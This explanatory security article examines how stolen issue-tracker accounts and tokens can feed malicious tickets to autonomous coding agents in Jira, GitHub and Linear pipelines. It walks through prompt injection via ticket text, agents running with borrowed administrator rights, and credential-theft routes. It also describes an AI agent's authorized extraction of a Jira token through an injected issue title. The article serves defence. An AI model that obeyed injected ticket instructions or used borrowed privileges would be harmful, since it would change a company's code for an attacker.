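# Compromised issue-tracker accounts as a way to inject work into autonomous coding pipelines

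## How does a ticket become code without a person writing it?

Software teams use an issue tracker, such as Jira, Linear or GitHub Issues, to record tasks, assign them and follow them until they are done. Each entry is a ticket, though GitHub calls it an issue and Jira calls it a work item. A ticket has a title, a description, comments, labels, an assignee and a status such as "To do" or "In progress". For most of the history of these systems, a ticket was a message between people. A tester described a fault, a manager set its priority, and a programmer read the ticket and wrote the fix. Jira began as a bug tracker, according to its maker, Atlassian.

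Many teams now give some tickets to a coding agent, an AI system that reads a task, edits code, runs commands and proposes the result with little or no supervision. *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub's description of the coding agent it sells, lists bug fixes, small new features, extra tests and documentation among the agent's jobs. A developer can pass a ticket to such an agent manually. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, describes a developer opening Jira, reading the ticket, copying it into the agent, then going back to report the result. An autonomous coding pipeline is software that replaces these manual steps by picking up tickets, starting coding agents on them and moving the results towards release.

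### One bug report, step by step

In a harmless case, a customer support employee files a ticket reporting that invoices for British customers print the month before the day. The company keeps its code in a GitHub repository, which stores a project's files and their history, and its developers use Copilot cloud agent.

The event that starts an agent is called a trigger, and it can be the creation, assignment, labelling or moving of a ticket. In the simplest set-up, the agent starts only when a developer reads the ticket and picks Copilot from the list of assignees. *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, a Microsoft training unit, describes what happens next. The agent adds an eyes emoji to the ticket to acknowledge it. It then creates a branch, a separate line of the code where changes do not affect the main version. Finally, it opens a draft pull request, a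 proposed change that people can review before it joins the main code, and begins a session.

Much of the prompt, the text the AI model works from, comes from the ticket. When a ticket is assigned to the agent, GitHub passes along the title, the description and any existing comments, but not comments added later. The developer may also add guidance, such as which files to modify. If the ticket is in Jira, GitHub also includes labels and custom fields such as acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished work must meet. The ticket can also determine which repository the agent works in, because a user may name the repository in the description or a comment. Agents that run inside Jira may use attachments and details from other tickets on the same site, according to Atlassian's *Collaborate on work items with AI agents*. Text that customer support wrote for a colleague can therefore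 become part of the instructions to a program that can change the company's code.

The agent then works in a temporary development environment on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. It finds the code that formats dates on invoices, changes the format, and runs the project's tests and linters (programs that look for common mistakes in code). GitHub limits each session to 59 minutes, and each task to one repository, one branch and one pull request. As it works, the agent pushes its changes to the branch and adds status messages to the pull request's text.

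When the agent finishes, it requests a review. The repository's automated workflows, which may test or build the software again, do not run on the pull request until someone with write access to the repository approves them. A reviewer reads the change and either merges it or sends it back with comments. Since March 2026, pull requests for work that began in Jira have included a link to the original ticket and the Jira context that the agent received, which helps the reviewer work out why the change exists (GitHub, 2026). After the merge, the company releases the corrected date format to customers through its normal process.

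Neither the support employee nor the developer wrote any code. The developer made one decision, which was to give this ticket to an agent.

### Who or what starts the work

Not every pipeline keeps that decision. Current designs are much the same from the prompt to the pull request, and differ mainly in how a ticket reaches an agent.

**A person assigns the ticket.** This is the design in the invoice example, and it works from other trackers too. With GitHub's app for Jira, a user assigns the ticket to Copilot or mentions it in a comment. The user must first connect a personal GitHub account and must have write access to the repository where the agent will work. Atlassian lets users call Cursor, another company's coding agent, in the same two ways. Atlassian says that in Jira the agent acts on behalf of the person who called it and can reach only the information that person is allowed to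 see. In this design, a person has at least chosen the ticket, though they may only have skimmed it.

**A rule starts the agent.** Jira has long let administrators automate routine steps, such as notifying a team when a ticket changes status. In July 2026 Atlassian extended these rules to coding agents, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Atlassian evolves Jira into an orchestration hub for developers and AI agents* (2026). A rule has a trigger, optional conditions and a series of actions, which can now include running GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude. Atlassian calls this arrangement an "open control plane" in *Connect any coding agent to your system of record*.

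One of its examples is close to the invoice case. A monitoring alert fires, a bug ticket appears in Jira, and a rule starts an agent. The agent collects operating data and the team's written procedures, looks for the cause, drafts a pull request and attaches a summary of its investigation to the ticket. If the invoice company had a rule that sent every new ticket labeled "bug" to Copilot, the support employee would have started the agent by filing the report with that label, and nobody would have thought about the request as code until someone reviewed the pull request.

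Only an administrator of a Jira space can write an automation rule for Jira's built-in coding agent, but any Jira user can trigger the rule, according to Atlassian's *Work with Jira Coding Agent in automations*. The administrator can fix the repository in advance, let a label choose it, or have the agent infer it from the ticket's description. In the last two cases, the text or labels that a user entered in the tracker determine which repository the agent changes. Atlassian also lets administrators attach an agent to a status or, in some kinds of project, to a column on the team's board. The agent then starts when any team member moves a ticket there, which is a routine action in an issue tracker.

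Atlassian's *Use third-party coding agents in Jira automation* labels the feature a beta and limits its triggers to new tickets and changes to a ticket's fields. But the launch announcement also describes a rule that goes through all open security tickets every morning. GitHub has a comparable feature for its own tracker, where opening an issue can start Copilot with a prompt that someone wrote once, in advance.

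**A program polls the tracker.** In the most autonomous design, a program continually checks the issue tracker and gives every open task an agent, so nobody has to assign tickets or write a rule for each kind. By late April 2026 OpenAI had published a specification for such a program, called Symphony. In *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, OpenAI engineers Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) explain that each engineer could manage three to five sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent, before switching between them became painful. They stopped supervising sessions and let the agents pull work from Linear, an issue tracker. On some teams the number of merged pull requests rose by 500% in the first three weeks.

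Symphony is a written specification with a sample implementation, and OpenAI encourages other companies to have their own agents build a version from it. By default, the service checks Linear every 30 seconds for tickets in the states "Todo" or "In Progress". It sorts them by priority and then by age, and runs up to ten agents at once unless the team changes the limit. A ticket qualifies if it has an identifier, a title and an active state, no agent is already working on it, and a slot is free. A ticket in "Todo" must also have no unfinished ticket blocking it. None of these conditions concerns the author, and the service's own record of a ticket has fields for the title, description, labels, priority and dates, but not for who wrote it.

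The service creates a separate working directory for each ticket and fills in a prompt template with the ticket's fields. The template lives in the code repository, where the team can review changes to it like any other code, but the ticket's text does not go through that review. If an agent crashes, the service restarts it after a delay. If the agent finishes a turn and the ticket is still in an active state, the service prompts it to continue. By default, a session can run for up to twenty turns of at most an hour each, and the service may then start another. People can stop the work by moving the ticket out of the active states, and the service then ends the run at its next check.

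A successful run often ends in a state such as "Human Review", where the ticket waits for a person. The specification leaves the rest of the safety policy to whoever implements it, including whether the agent needs approval to run commands and how strictly to sandbox it, which means restricting what it can reach. At OpenAI, the automation continues after review. Once a ticket reaches the "Merging" state, the system watches the automated tests, resolves conflicts with other changes and retries failed checks. The engineers are confident that the change will reach the main code without constant human attention.

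One ticket can also lead to several more that no human wrote, because OpenAI's agents file new tickets when they notice an improvement outside their current task. People can evaluate and schedule those tickets later, and agents carry out many of them.

OpenAI does not plan to maintain Symphony as a product, but Atlassian is bringing the same idea to Jira. It has announced "agent loops", which continuously scan the backlog for well-defined, unassigned tickets, pass them to Jira's coding agent and open pull requests that are ready for review. The feature was in private early access when it was announced, as ITPro's *Atlassian introduces 'always-on' capabilities for agentic development workflows* also reported. Atlassian says that developers still decide whether to merge the code.

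### What changes when the tracker can start work

Issue trackers exist to coordinate people, and companies have good reason to let many of their staff write in them. Support employees report faults, designers ask for changes, and a mistaken or foolish ticket only wastes a few minutes of a colleague's time. Once a rule or a polling service connects the tracker to a coding agent, anyone with the same write access can start automated work on the company's code. OpenAI presents this as an advantage of Symphony, because its product manager and designer can request features directly without opening the repository or managing a Codex session. But the security of the code then depends partly on the security of every account that can create, edit, label or move a ticket, which few companies will have considered when protecting their tracker.

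The weakness most often discussed in this setting is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows them instead of its operator's instructions. That material can be a web page, an email or a file, and here it is a ticket. The attack is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the ticket's contents as one text, and has to work out from the wording and context which parts to obey.

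How such an attack proceeds depends heavily on who wrote the ticket. The attacker may be an outsider who has no account at the company and can only file issues on a project that accepts them from the public. Pipeline designers anticipate this attacker. Copilot's automations do not run in public repositories, and by default they ignore events from users without write access. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes this measure as a way to reduce the risk of prompt injection. A repository's team can switch that filter off. An outsider can also hope that an employee will read a plausible bug report and assign it to an agent by hand, which would give the outsider's text the employee's authorization.

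The other attacker uses a compromised account, which is a genuine account that the attacker controls directly or through an access token. An access token is a secret string that lets a program act for an account without logging in again. Pipelines depend on these tokens. The Claude agent for Jira, for instance, needs Atlassian's customers to supply one that can read repositories, push branches and open pull requests on GitHub. A program can also use a personal access token with the right permissions to start work, by creating a GitHub issue and assigning it to Copilot through GitHub's programming interface.

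The tracker and any agent that takes work from it treat a ticket from a compromised account as if a colleague had written it. GitHub's default filter does not stop the ticket if the account has write access, and Jira's rules fire as they would for the real owner. The attacker may hide a prompt injection in the ticket but often doesn't need to, because the operator set the agent up to follow plain requests like those in the team's other tickets.

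## Why does the pipeline treat a ticket as trusted work?

In the invoice example, a support employee wrote the ticket, a developer assigned it, and Copilot changed the code. In *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*, Zhade (2025) asks whether the order came from the person who filed the ticket or the person who assigned it. Both had a part in it. The support employee supplied most of the text Copilot read. The developer started Copilot, and the work depended on the developer's access to the code. Anyone who designs a pipeline has to decide separately who may start the agent, whose text it reads, and whose rights it uses.

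A product can enforce some of these rules more strictly than others. An attacker whose stolen account satisfies only one of them can sometimes rely on the account owner's colleague, or on an automation rule that colleague wrote, to satisfy the rest.

### Who may start the agent

GitHub ties this decision to write access, the right to change a repository's code. Only users with write access can set Copilot cloud agent to work. The rule is easy to defend, since these users could make the change themselves. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate system in which a team describes an agent's job in a workflow file, by default lets administrators, maintainers and people with write access trigger a workflow, though a team can change that list. Under these defaults, neither product would start work for an attacker who took over the support employee's account if that account had no write access. The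 check also has to work as intended, and the one in the GitHub Action for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had flaws.

Jira is much more permissive, since Atlassian lets any Jira user trigger an automation that an administrator has written. The administrator has in effect approved a whole class of tickets before most of them are written. An attacker can therefore use the stolen support account, which could start nothing in GitHub, to start a coding agent in Jira by filing a bug report.

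Both rules can also apply in the same pipeline. GitHub lets a Jira automation start Copilot, and it requires write access to the repository for work that begins in Jira. But according to Atlassian's *Automation basics*, a connection from a Jira rule to an outside product acts as the person who set it up. If the Copilot action works the same way, that person's write access could satisfy GitHub's check even when the ticket's author has no write access.

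Linear pays more attention to where a ticket came from. Tickets can enter Linear from Slack messages or from emails to a particular address, and Linear's *Automations* says these tickets start an automation only if someone has enabled their source for it. A workspace owner controls which sources are available. Linear also considers who submitted or reviewed the content, so creating a ticket inside Linear is not enough for it to qualify. Teams that send new tickets to Linear's own coding agent can also filter them by creator, but this filter would still accept tickets from a compromised account on the approved list.

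At the other extreme, OpenAI's polling program, Symphony, starts an agent for every open task, so anyone with permission to open a ticket can effectively start an agent.

The number of actions that can start an agent is also growing. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) describes how, since August 2026, a comment can start a Copilot automation if it contains text the automation's creator chose. One suggested use is commenting on a ticket to have the agent investigate an error log. Someone with a stolen account that has write access could therefore start work on an old ticket without editing it or filing a new one.

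### Whose text the agent reads

People with permission to start a coding agent often start it on text written by people without that permission, as is usually the case with bug reports. GitHub relies on the person who assigns a ticket to Copilot to look at it first, and Zhade points out that this only works if that person can see everything the agent will read. Otherwise, an outsider could write instructions in invisible characters, and a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, would assign the ticket without knowing they were there. GitHub tries to remove invisible characters and text hidden in the page's markup before the agent receives the ticket, and it withholds comments by users without write access. It doesn't withhold the ticket's description, so a stranger's visible words still reach the agent once a maintainer assigns the ticket.

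When a rule starts the agent, nobody looks first, and software has to sort the text. GitHub Agentic Workflows has an explicit scheme for this, called integrity filtering. The agent reads GitHub through a gateway, a program that handles its requests for tickets, comments and pull requests. The gateway gives each item an integrity level, removes any item below the team's chosen minimum, and passes on the rest. It also logs what it removed. The level depends on the author's relationship to the repository and on whether a maintainer has endorsed the item, for instance by merging it. GitHub defines five levels:

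| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and changes already in the main version of the code, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by the repository's owner, by members of the organization that owns it and by invited collaborators; pull requests on public repositories that do not come from a separate copy of the code; everything in a private repository; items by trusted bots and by users the team lists as trusted |
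| Unapproved | Items by people GitHub classes as contributors or first-time contributors |
| None | All other items, including those by people new to GitHub or with no connection to the repository |
| Blocked | Items by users on the team's block list, which never reach the agent |

A team can set the minimum at any level except "blocked". If it chooses "approved", the agent sees only approved and merged items. GitHub applies that minimum by default on public repositories but applies no filter on private ones unless the team asks for one.

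The scheme in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* is based on a formal model called decentralized information flow control. Every item carries a set of integrity tags, and an agent may read an item only if its tags include all those in the agent's minimum set. A component called a guard assigns the tags using information about GitHub's authors and merges, and a separate program compares them as meaningless strings. The designers can therefore add another data source by writing a new guard without changing the comparison program, and they name Jira as one they want to cover. But the comparison is only as good as the information the guard uses, which for a new ticket is mainly the account that posted it.

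Only pull requests and code changes can reach the "merged" level, so a pipeline agent that works from tickets needs a minimum level of "approved" or lower. In a private repository, every ticket is already approved. GitHub presumably reasons that nobody can post there without an invitation, which is fair with respect to outsiders. But most companies keep their products in private repositories, where the basic levels don't distinguish between tickets from the lead developer, a new trainee and someone who stole the trainee's password. A team has to add its own exceptions, such as labels that raise or lower the trust level of a single ticket.

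On a public repository the levels have more effect, but "approved" still includes accounts without write access, because GitHub defines a member as anyone who belongs to the organization that owns the repository. Under the default settings, a stolen member's account that can only read the code could not start an agentic workflow, but its comments would still count as approved when somebody else started one.

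The built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot. If Copilot reads a stranger's report and files a follow-up ticket, the new ticket counts as approved because Copilot filed it, regardless of what text led Copilot to write it.

GitHub Next acknowledges that the main weakness is a stolen maintainer account. If an attacker uses one to post malicious comments throughout a repository, the system will label them all as approved. The designers rely on other layers to limit the damage, including a network firewall and a sandbox around the agent. Once someone discovers the theft, a team can also add the account to its block list, which overrides everything else. GitHub's sample settings include a blocked user named "compromised-account".

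### Whose rights the agent uses

The third decision has a long history in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and Hardy's team had given it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

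A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sets of rights, one of its own and one from the user, with no way to tell the operating system which set to apply to a particular file. He doubted that checking for forbidden file names would work, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. He preferred to use capabilities, objects that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. Users would have to give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

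A coding agent in an automated pipeline is in much the same position as the compiler, since it takes a ticket from one person and has rights from another, but it is harder to fix. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He therefore wants designers to limit what the system can do after an attack succeeds. He recommends, for example, that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X.

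The rule is attractive, but it would defeat one purpose of many ticket pipelines, which is to let people outside the development team get changes made. Under the rule, an agent working on the invoice ticket would have only the support employee's rights to the code. The support employee has none, so the agent could not fix the date format. To make the change, the agent needs somebody else's rights.

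When a person starts the Jira Coding Agent directly, the agent acts only for that person and cannot exceed their permissions, according to Atlassian's *Generate code from a work item in Jira*. That person appears as the author of the pull request. An automation may run with nobody present, so its administrator has to choose a session owner, the person under whose account and permissions the agent runs. Atlassian lets the administrator choose the connection owner, the user who triggered the rule, or the ticket's assignee.

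What happens to a malicious ticket depends heavily on the setting. Suppose an attacker controls the support employee's Jira account, which can create and edit tickets but has no access to the code. The lead developer wrote a rule that sends every new ticket labeled "bug" to the Jira Coding Agent, and also set up the rule's connection to the agent. The attacker files a malicious ticket with that label.

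If the session owner is the connection owner, the agent runs as the lead developer, who may know nothing about it. Every ticket filed from the lowest-ranking account in the tracker then starts a session that has the rights of one of the highest-ranking accounts and uses the lead developer's AI credits. Atlassian suggests this setting for flows that do not run on a ticket, such as scheduled ones, where there may be no better candidate for session owner.

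If the session owner is the user who triggered the rule, the run belongs to the support account. If the agent is also subject to the same limit as when a person starts it directly, it cannot reach the repository, and the attacker gains nothing. This setting comes closest to the rule that David C recommends. But the person who triggers a rule may not be the person who wrote the ticket. If the agent started when a ticket moved to "Ready", the attacker could write the description and wait for a developer to move the ticket during routine planning, and the session would then run with the developer's rights.

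Under the assignee setting, the attacker's access depends on who fills in the assignee field. If a ticket has no assignee, the flow fails and no session starts. If the company automatically assigns new bugs to a developer, the attacker gets that developer's rights. If the support account is allowed to assign tickets, the attacker can choose whose rights to use, which is arguably worse than getting those of a fixed connection owner.

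Atlassian has recognized this problem in its own coding agent, Rovo Dev. *Enable Jira MCP tool access for Rovo Dev in Jira Automation*, a record in the company's public tracker, explains why sessions started by an automation rule ran in a restricted mode. The sessions ran as the person who had set up the rule, even when someone else had triggered it, which created a risk of prompt injection and privilege escalation (gaining rights one was never given). Atlassian therefore removed the agent's tools for reading and writing in Jira and in Confluence, its system for shared documents. The agent could still copy the repository, create a branch and open a draft pull request.

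The record is a customer's request to loosen the restriction so that the agent could read a ticket's acceptance criteria, update its status and add comments. The proposal was to let administrators switch the tools back on, with limits and logging. Atlassian still describes a restricted mode for automations, in which the agent does not read Confluence pages that the session owner could open. This protects the company's documents but does much less against a malicious ticket, because the agent keeps the abilities an attacker needs to get code written. Administrators can also insert values from the ticket into the agent's instructions, so ticket data can still get into the prompt.

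An administrator who considers whose permissions an agent uses may still misread the settings. Each Jira automation rule has an actor, the user who performs the rule's actions, as Atlassian's *Automation Rule Actor vs Automation Rule Owner* explains. In another Atlassian record, *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook*, a user reported setting the actor to whoever triggered a rule that ran one of Atlassian's general AI agents. When a person with limited permissions ran the rule, the agent's answer included a link to a Confluence page that this person was not allowed to open. Confluence refused access when the person clicked the link, so only the link leaked. The same agent left such pages out in a direct chat. Atlassian replied that the automation's behavior was intended, because automations must work with no user present and their agents always use the permissions of the connection's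 user.

In *Discussing governance for Rovo agents within Automation flows*, Zimmerman (2026) asked on Atlassian's forum how other administrators dealt with the same pattern. In reply, Wallace Chen, an Atlassian employee, labelled the default arrangement an "escalation risk" and pointed to agent accounts, which Atlassian had announced that month. Each agent gets its own identity, and administrators give it only the access it needs. Another forum member worried that large companies would struggle to manage hundreds of extra identities. An agent account limits the access anyone can borrow and keeps the lead developer's wider access out of reach. But a coding agent must be able to change code, so the support account would still borrow that right.

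Other vendors handle this differently. When a rule in Linear hands new tickets to Codex, the task runs under the account of the person who created the ticket, according to OpenAI's *Use Codex in Linear*. The ticket's author is then usually the person whose permissions Codex uses, which removes much of the confusion. But an attacker with a developer's account can still do anything through Codex that the developer can. For Copilot automations, GitHub attributes the pull requests to whoever created the automation and does not let that person approve them.

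GitHub Agentic Workflows can run an agent without any write permission. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a design in which the agent submits a structured request, such as one to open a pull request, and a separate job with its own permissions carries it out if the team has allowed that kind of action. This is fairly close in spirit to Hardy's remedy, because the team decides in advance which actions the agent can request. A malicious ticket can still lead to a pull request if the team allows pull requests.

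### What an account can prove

There is a good case for basing trust on accounts. On a public repository with open reporting, anyone with a GitHub account could file a malicious ticket. A filter that accepts tickets only from members and collaborators, a small group that someone chose, excludes strangers.

The main alternative to identity filtering is to look for malicious content, which GitHub Next describes as a cat-and-mouse game. Attackers rephrase their instructions, split them between several fields or surround them with harmless text, and maintainers have to decide how strict to be before false alarms make the system unusable. David C makes a similar point about lists of forbidden phrases, because an attack can be reworded in endless ways. Rewording does not get an outsider past an identity filter. They have to take over a member's account or persuade an insider to pass the text on,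 and both are harder than posting a comment. Identity filtering is probably worth having for a project that strangers can write to, even if it does nothing about stolen accounts.

A valid login or access token shows only that someone holds the credentials for an account. A company that treats the ticket as trusted work also assumes that the account's owner wrote the text and that the request is sound. None of the rules in these products tests either assumption.

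Trusting a ticket because of the account that filed it assumes that the account's owner wrote the text and that the request is safe. Both assumptions can fail without an attacker. When a developer pastes a customer's email into a ticket, the pipeline treats the customer's words as the developer's, and an honest manager can ask for a change that weakens security without realizing it. Colleagues often catch such mistakes because they know the person or ask why the change is necessary. With a compromised account, the text comes from an attacker and the request may be harmful, but the account still has write access, belongs to the organization and is the session owner.

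## How are tracker accounts taken over, and what does single sign-on stop?

An attacker can file a ticket as one of a company's employees by using that employee's password, access token or session cookie (the data a browser stores to keep a user logged in). Criminals and security researchers have obtained such credentials from large companies. Many companies protect their trackers with single sign-on (SSO), which lets people log in to many services through one central identity provider that can enforce its own checks. SSO helps a lot against stolen passwords but much less against stolen tokens.

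### Guessed, reused and phished passwords

The Apache Software Foundation's *apache.org incident report for 04092010* (2010) describes an early break-in at the foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Attackers opened a ticket in the foundation's Jira that reported an error and included a link. The link exploited a flaw in Jira to steal the session cookie of anyone who clicked it while logged in, and several administrators did. At the same time, the attackers tried hundreds of thousands of passwords at the login page. One of the two methods gave them an administrator's account the next day.

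They then had Jira send password-reset emails to the foundation's administrators. The administrators assumed Jira had a bug, logged in with the temporary passwords and changed them back to their usual ones. The attackers' software recorded those passwords, and one of them also worked for an account with full control of the server.

Phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up their login details, has worked even on major technology companies. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that phishing text messages sent in the summer of 2022 let the crime group Scattered Spider into at least a dozen of them. In April 2026, a senior member of the group pleaded guilty over the attacks.

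### Malware and the HellCat intrusions

Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords, session cookies and other sensitive data from an infected computer. Criminals sell the stolen data or use it themselves. In 2025 an extortion group called HellCat became known for using Jira passwords stolen this way.

Its intrusion at Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, in January 2025 is the closest of these cases to a malicious ticket. Gal reports in *Telefonica Breach* that the attackers told Hudson Rock, which sells warnings based on data from infostealers, that they had infected more than 15 employees' computers. Hudson Rock did not have the exact credentials they used, but it had logins to the same Jira site from ten Telefónica employees whose computers were infected in 2024. About two-thirds of the Telefónica passwords in its database were weak, and those for the Jira site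 were weaker still, so guessing might have worked too.

Once inside, the attackers used an employee's account to file a ticket saying that the employee was getting an error when logging in to a server, despite using the right address. They wanted two administrators to reveal the correct server so that they could try passwords on it until one worked, and Gal reports that the trick succeeded. The ticket needed no technical exploit because it looked like a colleague asking for help. Telefónica acknowledged the intrusion into its ticketing system and reset the passwords of affected accounts, according to SC Media's *Telefónica hack disclosed following data exposure*.

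Two months later a HellCat member who called himself Rey published internal files from the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. *Jaguar Land Rover Breached by HELLCAT Ransomware Group Using Its Infostealer Playbook* (Gal, 2025) reports that the Jira login he used belonged to an LG Electronics employee with an account on the carmaker's tracker. Within days a second attacker used another LG login to take an estimated 350 gigabytes more. An infostealer had captured that login in 2021, and it still worked about four years later.

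In April 2025, Hudson Rock linked four more victims to HellCat: the publishing platform HighWire Press, the software companies Asseco Poland and Racami, and the betting company LeoVegas. It found Jira credentials for each in infostealer data from 2022 or 2024. In *HELLCAT Ransomware Group Strikes Again*, Gal (2025) first says the research confirms that stolen Jira credentials caused all four breaches, but later says HellCat "likely used" the ones in the database. The second wording is safer because a matching password in old data shows only that the group could have bought it, and Hudson Rock has a commercial interest in the connection.

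The general pattern is still credible. Rey publicly confirmed that he entered Jaguar Land Rover through Jira, though the company had not confirmed anything when SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Group Claims Attacks on Ascom, Jaguar Land Rover* appeared. Ascom, a Swiss telecommunications company, confirmed that an attack in March 2025 had targeted its technical ticketing system. HellCat wanted data to sell or use for extortion, and none of these reports describes it starting a coding agent. But whoever filed the Telefónica ticket could have used the same account to file one for a coding agent just as easily, if Telefónica had connected an agent to its tracker.

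### A Jira token in a GitHub workflow

Access tokens often sit in the automation that connects one system to another. Snowflake, a cloud data company, had such a token in the public GitHub repository for its .NET connector, which lets programs built on Microsoft's .NET platform use Snowflake's service. When anyone opened an issue there, a workflow used a Jira token to create a matching ticket in Snowflake's internal Jira.

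On June 18, 2026, Snowflake merged a change to this workflow from a pull request that had been open for more than ten months. The old version treated the title of a GitHub issue purely as data. In the new version, GitHub pasted the title into a script before running it, so a stranger could run commands by putting them in an issue title. The script tried to escape quotation marks, but only after GitHub had inserted the title, which was too late. A condition at the top, apparently meant to filter out one bot, checked a field that doesn't exist when someone opens an issue, so it let everyone through.

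Five days later, Red Agent, an AI agent run by the security company Wiz, found the flaw while scanning Snowflake's repositories under Snowflake's vulnerability reporting program. Wiz (2026) reports that the agent opened an issue with a title written to make the workflow send out the token, the email address of the token's account and the address of the Jira site. The first attempt failed with an error. The agent worked out the cause, corrected the title and had the token within seconds, without human help.

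The token belonged to a quality-assurance account and could read projects for engineering, security compliance and vulnerability reports. Wiz does not mention write access, but *Five days, an issue title and a Jira token* (2026), an analysis of the public repository by the IT company Everywan, explains that the workflow existed to create tickets. The token could therefore almost certainly create tickets in at least one project. The account's Jira permissions are not public, as The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* points out, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the token could also edit tickets or write in other projects.

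Snowflake repaired the workflow on June 23, the day Wiz reported the flaw, and replaced the token on June 24. Its logs, which it has not published, showed activity only from Wiz's own addresses. Even this quick response would have left an attacker with up to six days, and a polling program such as Symphony can pick up a new ticket in under a minute.

Much of the coverage in August concerned who wrote the faulty line. Wiz first said that a GitHub AI tool, Copilot Autofix, had introduced it, but withdrew the claim within hours. GitHub says that a person wrote the change and that Copilot Autofix neither contributed to it nor reviewed it. Who wrote the line makes little difference to the tracker's security, because Snowflake had stored a token with wide access where a mistake in one file could expose it.

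### Apps that keep their access

Companies also connect outside apps to their trackers and then forget about the apps. Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, had a breach of this kind in 2023. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) traces the breach to an earlier one at Okta, Cloudflare's identity provider, which exposed a large set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed one token and three service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people, because staff believed nothing used them.

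On November 14 the attacker tried to log in through Okta, but Cloudflare's system blocked the attempt. The next day the attacker got through Cloudflare's gateway with the forgotten token, which was made for the Moveworks app. The attacker then entered Jira with a service account that belonged to Smartsheet, a planning app, and had administrator rights in Jira. The attacker read 36 tickets, including some about replacing secrets, bypassing multi-factor login and Cloudflare's own response to the Okta breach.

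The attacker then used Smartsheet's account to create an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary Cloudflare employee's, and added it to several groups. This fake account, which existed for a week, was a backup in case Cloudflare disabled Smartsheet's account. On November 23 the attacker added Smartsheet's account to an administrator group, which set off an automatic alert. Staff disabled Smartsheet's account 35 minutes after the alert and the fake account 48 minutes after that.

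Cloudflare ran Jira on its own server, so some details would differ in Atlassian's cloud service. It also required employees to log in with hardware security keys, which are about the best protection against phishing. The keys helped keep the attacker out of other systems, but they did not protect credentials that no person used.

### Deceiving the people who control access

A help desk can usually reset a password or register a new phone for someone who has lost the old one, so an attacker who convinces the staff that they are the account's owner may not need to steal anything first. The best-known recent campaign of telephone deception targeted customers of Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, rather than users of an issue tracker. In 2025 a group used such calls to take more than a billion records from those customers, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). A company whose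 help desk can restore access to Jira or GitHub has the same weakness.

Attackers can also try to pay for access. KrebsOnSecurity reported in November 2025 that the group Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters had tried to recruit insiders at large companies. A recruited employee can log in from their usual computer with the right password and second factor, so no login check could distinguish that session from a legitimate one.

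An administrator locked out by a faulty SSO setting can contact Atlassian's support staff by email or voicemail and ask them to remove the setting or send an email that bypasses SSO, according to Atlassian's *FAQ* on the subject. Atlassian needs some process like this because one wrong setting can lock out a whole company, but the safety of that process depends on support staff recognizing the real administrator.

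### How single sign-on works

Suppose that the invoice company has set up SSO for Jira, and the support employee opens Jira in the morning.

1. The employee enters a work email address. Atlassian recognizes the address as belonging to a domain that the company has proved it owns, and sees that the company requires SSO for this user. It sends the browser to the company's identity provider.
2. The identity provider checks the employee. It may ask for a password and a second factor, such as a code or a hardware key, and it may check the computer as well.
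3. The identity provider gives the browser a login assertion, a signed statement of who has logged in, to take back to Atlassian. The statement contains the employee's email address and a permanent identifier.
4. Atlassian verifies the signature with a certificate that the company's administrator installed earlier. It also checks that the statement is addressed to Atlassian, answers a request that Atlassian made, and has not expired.
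5. Atlassian opens a session and gives the browser a cookie. From then on the browser shows the cookie, and Atlassian doesn't ask the identity provider again until the session ends.

This is the common SAML standard, which Atlassian's *Configure SAML single sign-on with an identity provider* explains for administrators. GitHub's version differs slightly when a company's developers use personal GitHub accounts. Each developer keeps their personal account, links it to a company identity, and must periodically log in through the identity provider to reach the company's repositories.

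The main benefit of single sign-on is that a company can require a second factor in one place for every connected service. Once a company uses SAML single sign-on, Atlassian stops applying its own password rules and two-step verification to those users because it expects the identity provider to do this. A company that turns on single sign-on but requires only a password at the identity provider could end up with weaker logins than before.

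An identity provider can also restrict which devices can log in, for example by refusing computers that the company doesn't manage. A thief who has a password but not an approved computer then can't log in. If the company runs the identity provider on its internal network, people can log in only from that network or through a VPN, a private connection into it.

SSO can also let the company shut an account in one place, but this works fully only with automatic provisioning, which copies changes from the company's staff directory into Jira. Without provisioning, Atlassian tells administrators to deactivate a user in both systems, because the user could otherwise still retrieve the company's data through Jira's API.

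### Which routes SSO closes

The table assumes that the identity provider requires a second factor.

| Route into the tracker | Effect of SSO | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed, reused or malware-stolen password | Stops | Accounts that the company left outside SSO |
| Phished login | Narrows | Fake pages that also capture a one-time code |
| Stolen live session | Narrows | Access until the session ends |
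| Personal token for Jira | No effect | Access until the token expires or someone revokes it |
| Personal token for GitHub | Narrows | Tokens that their owner has authorized for the company |
| Service account or third-party app | No effect | Whatever access the company gave the program |
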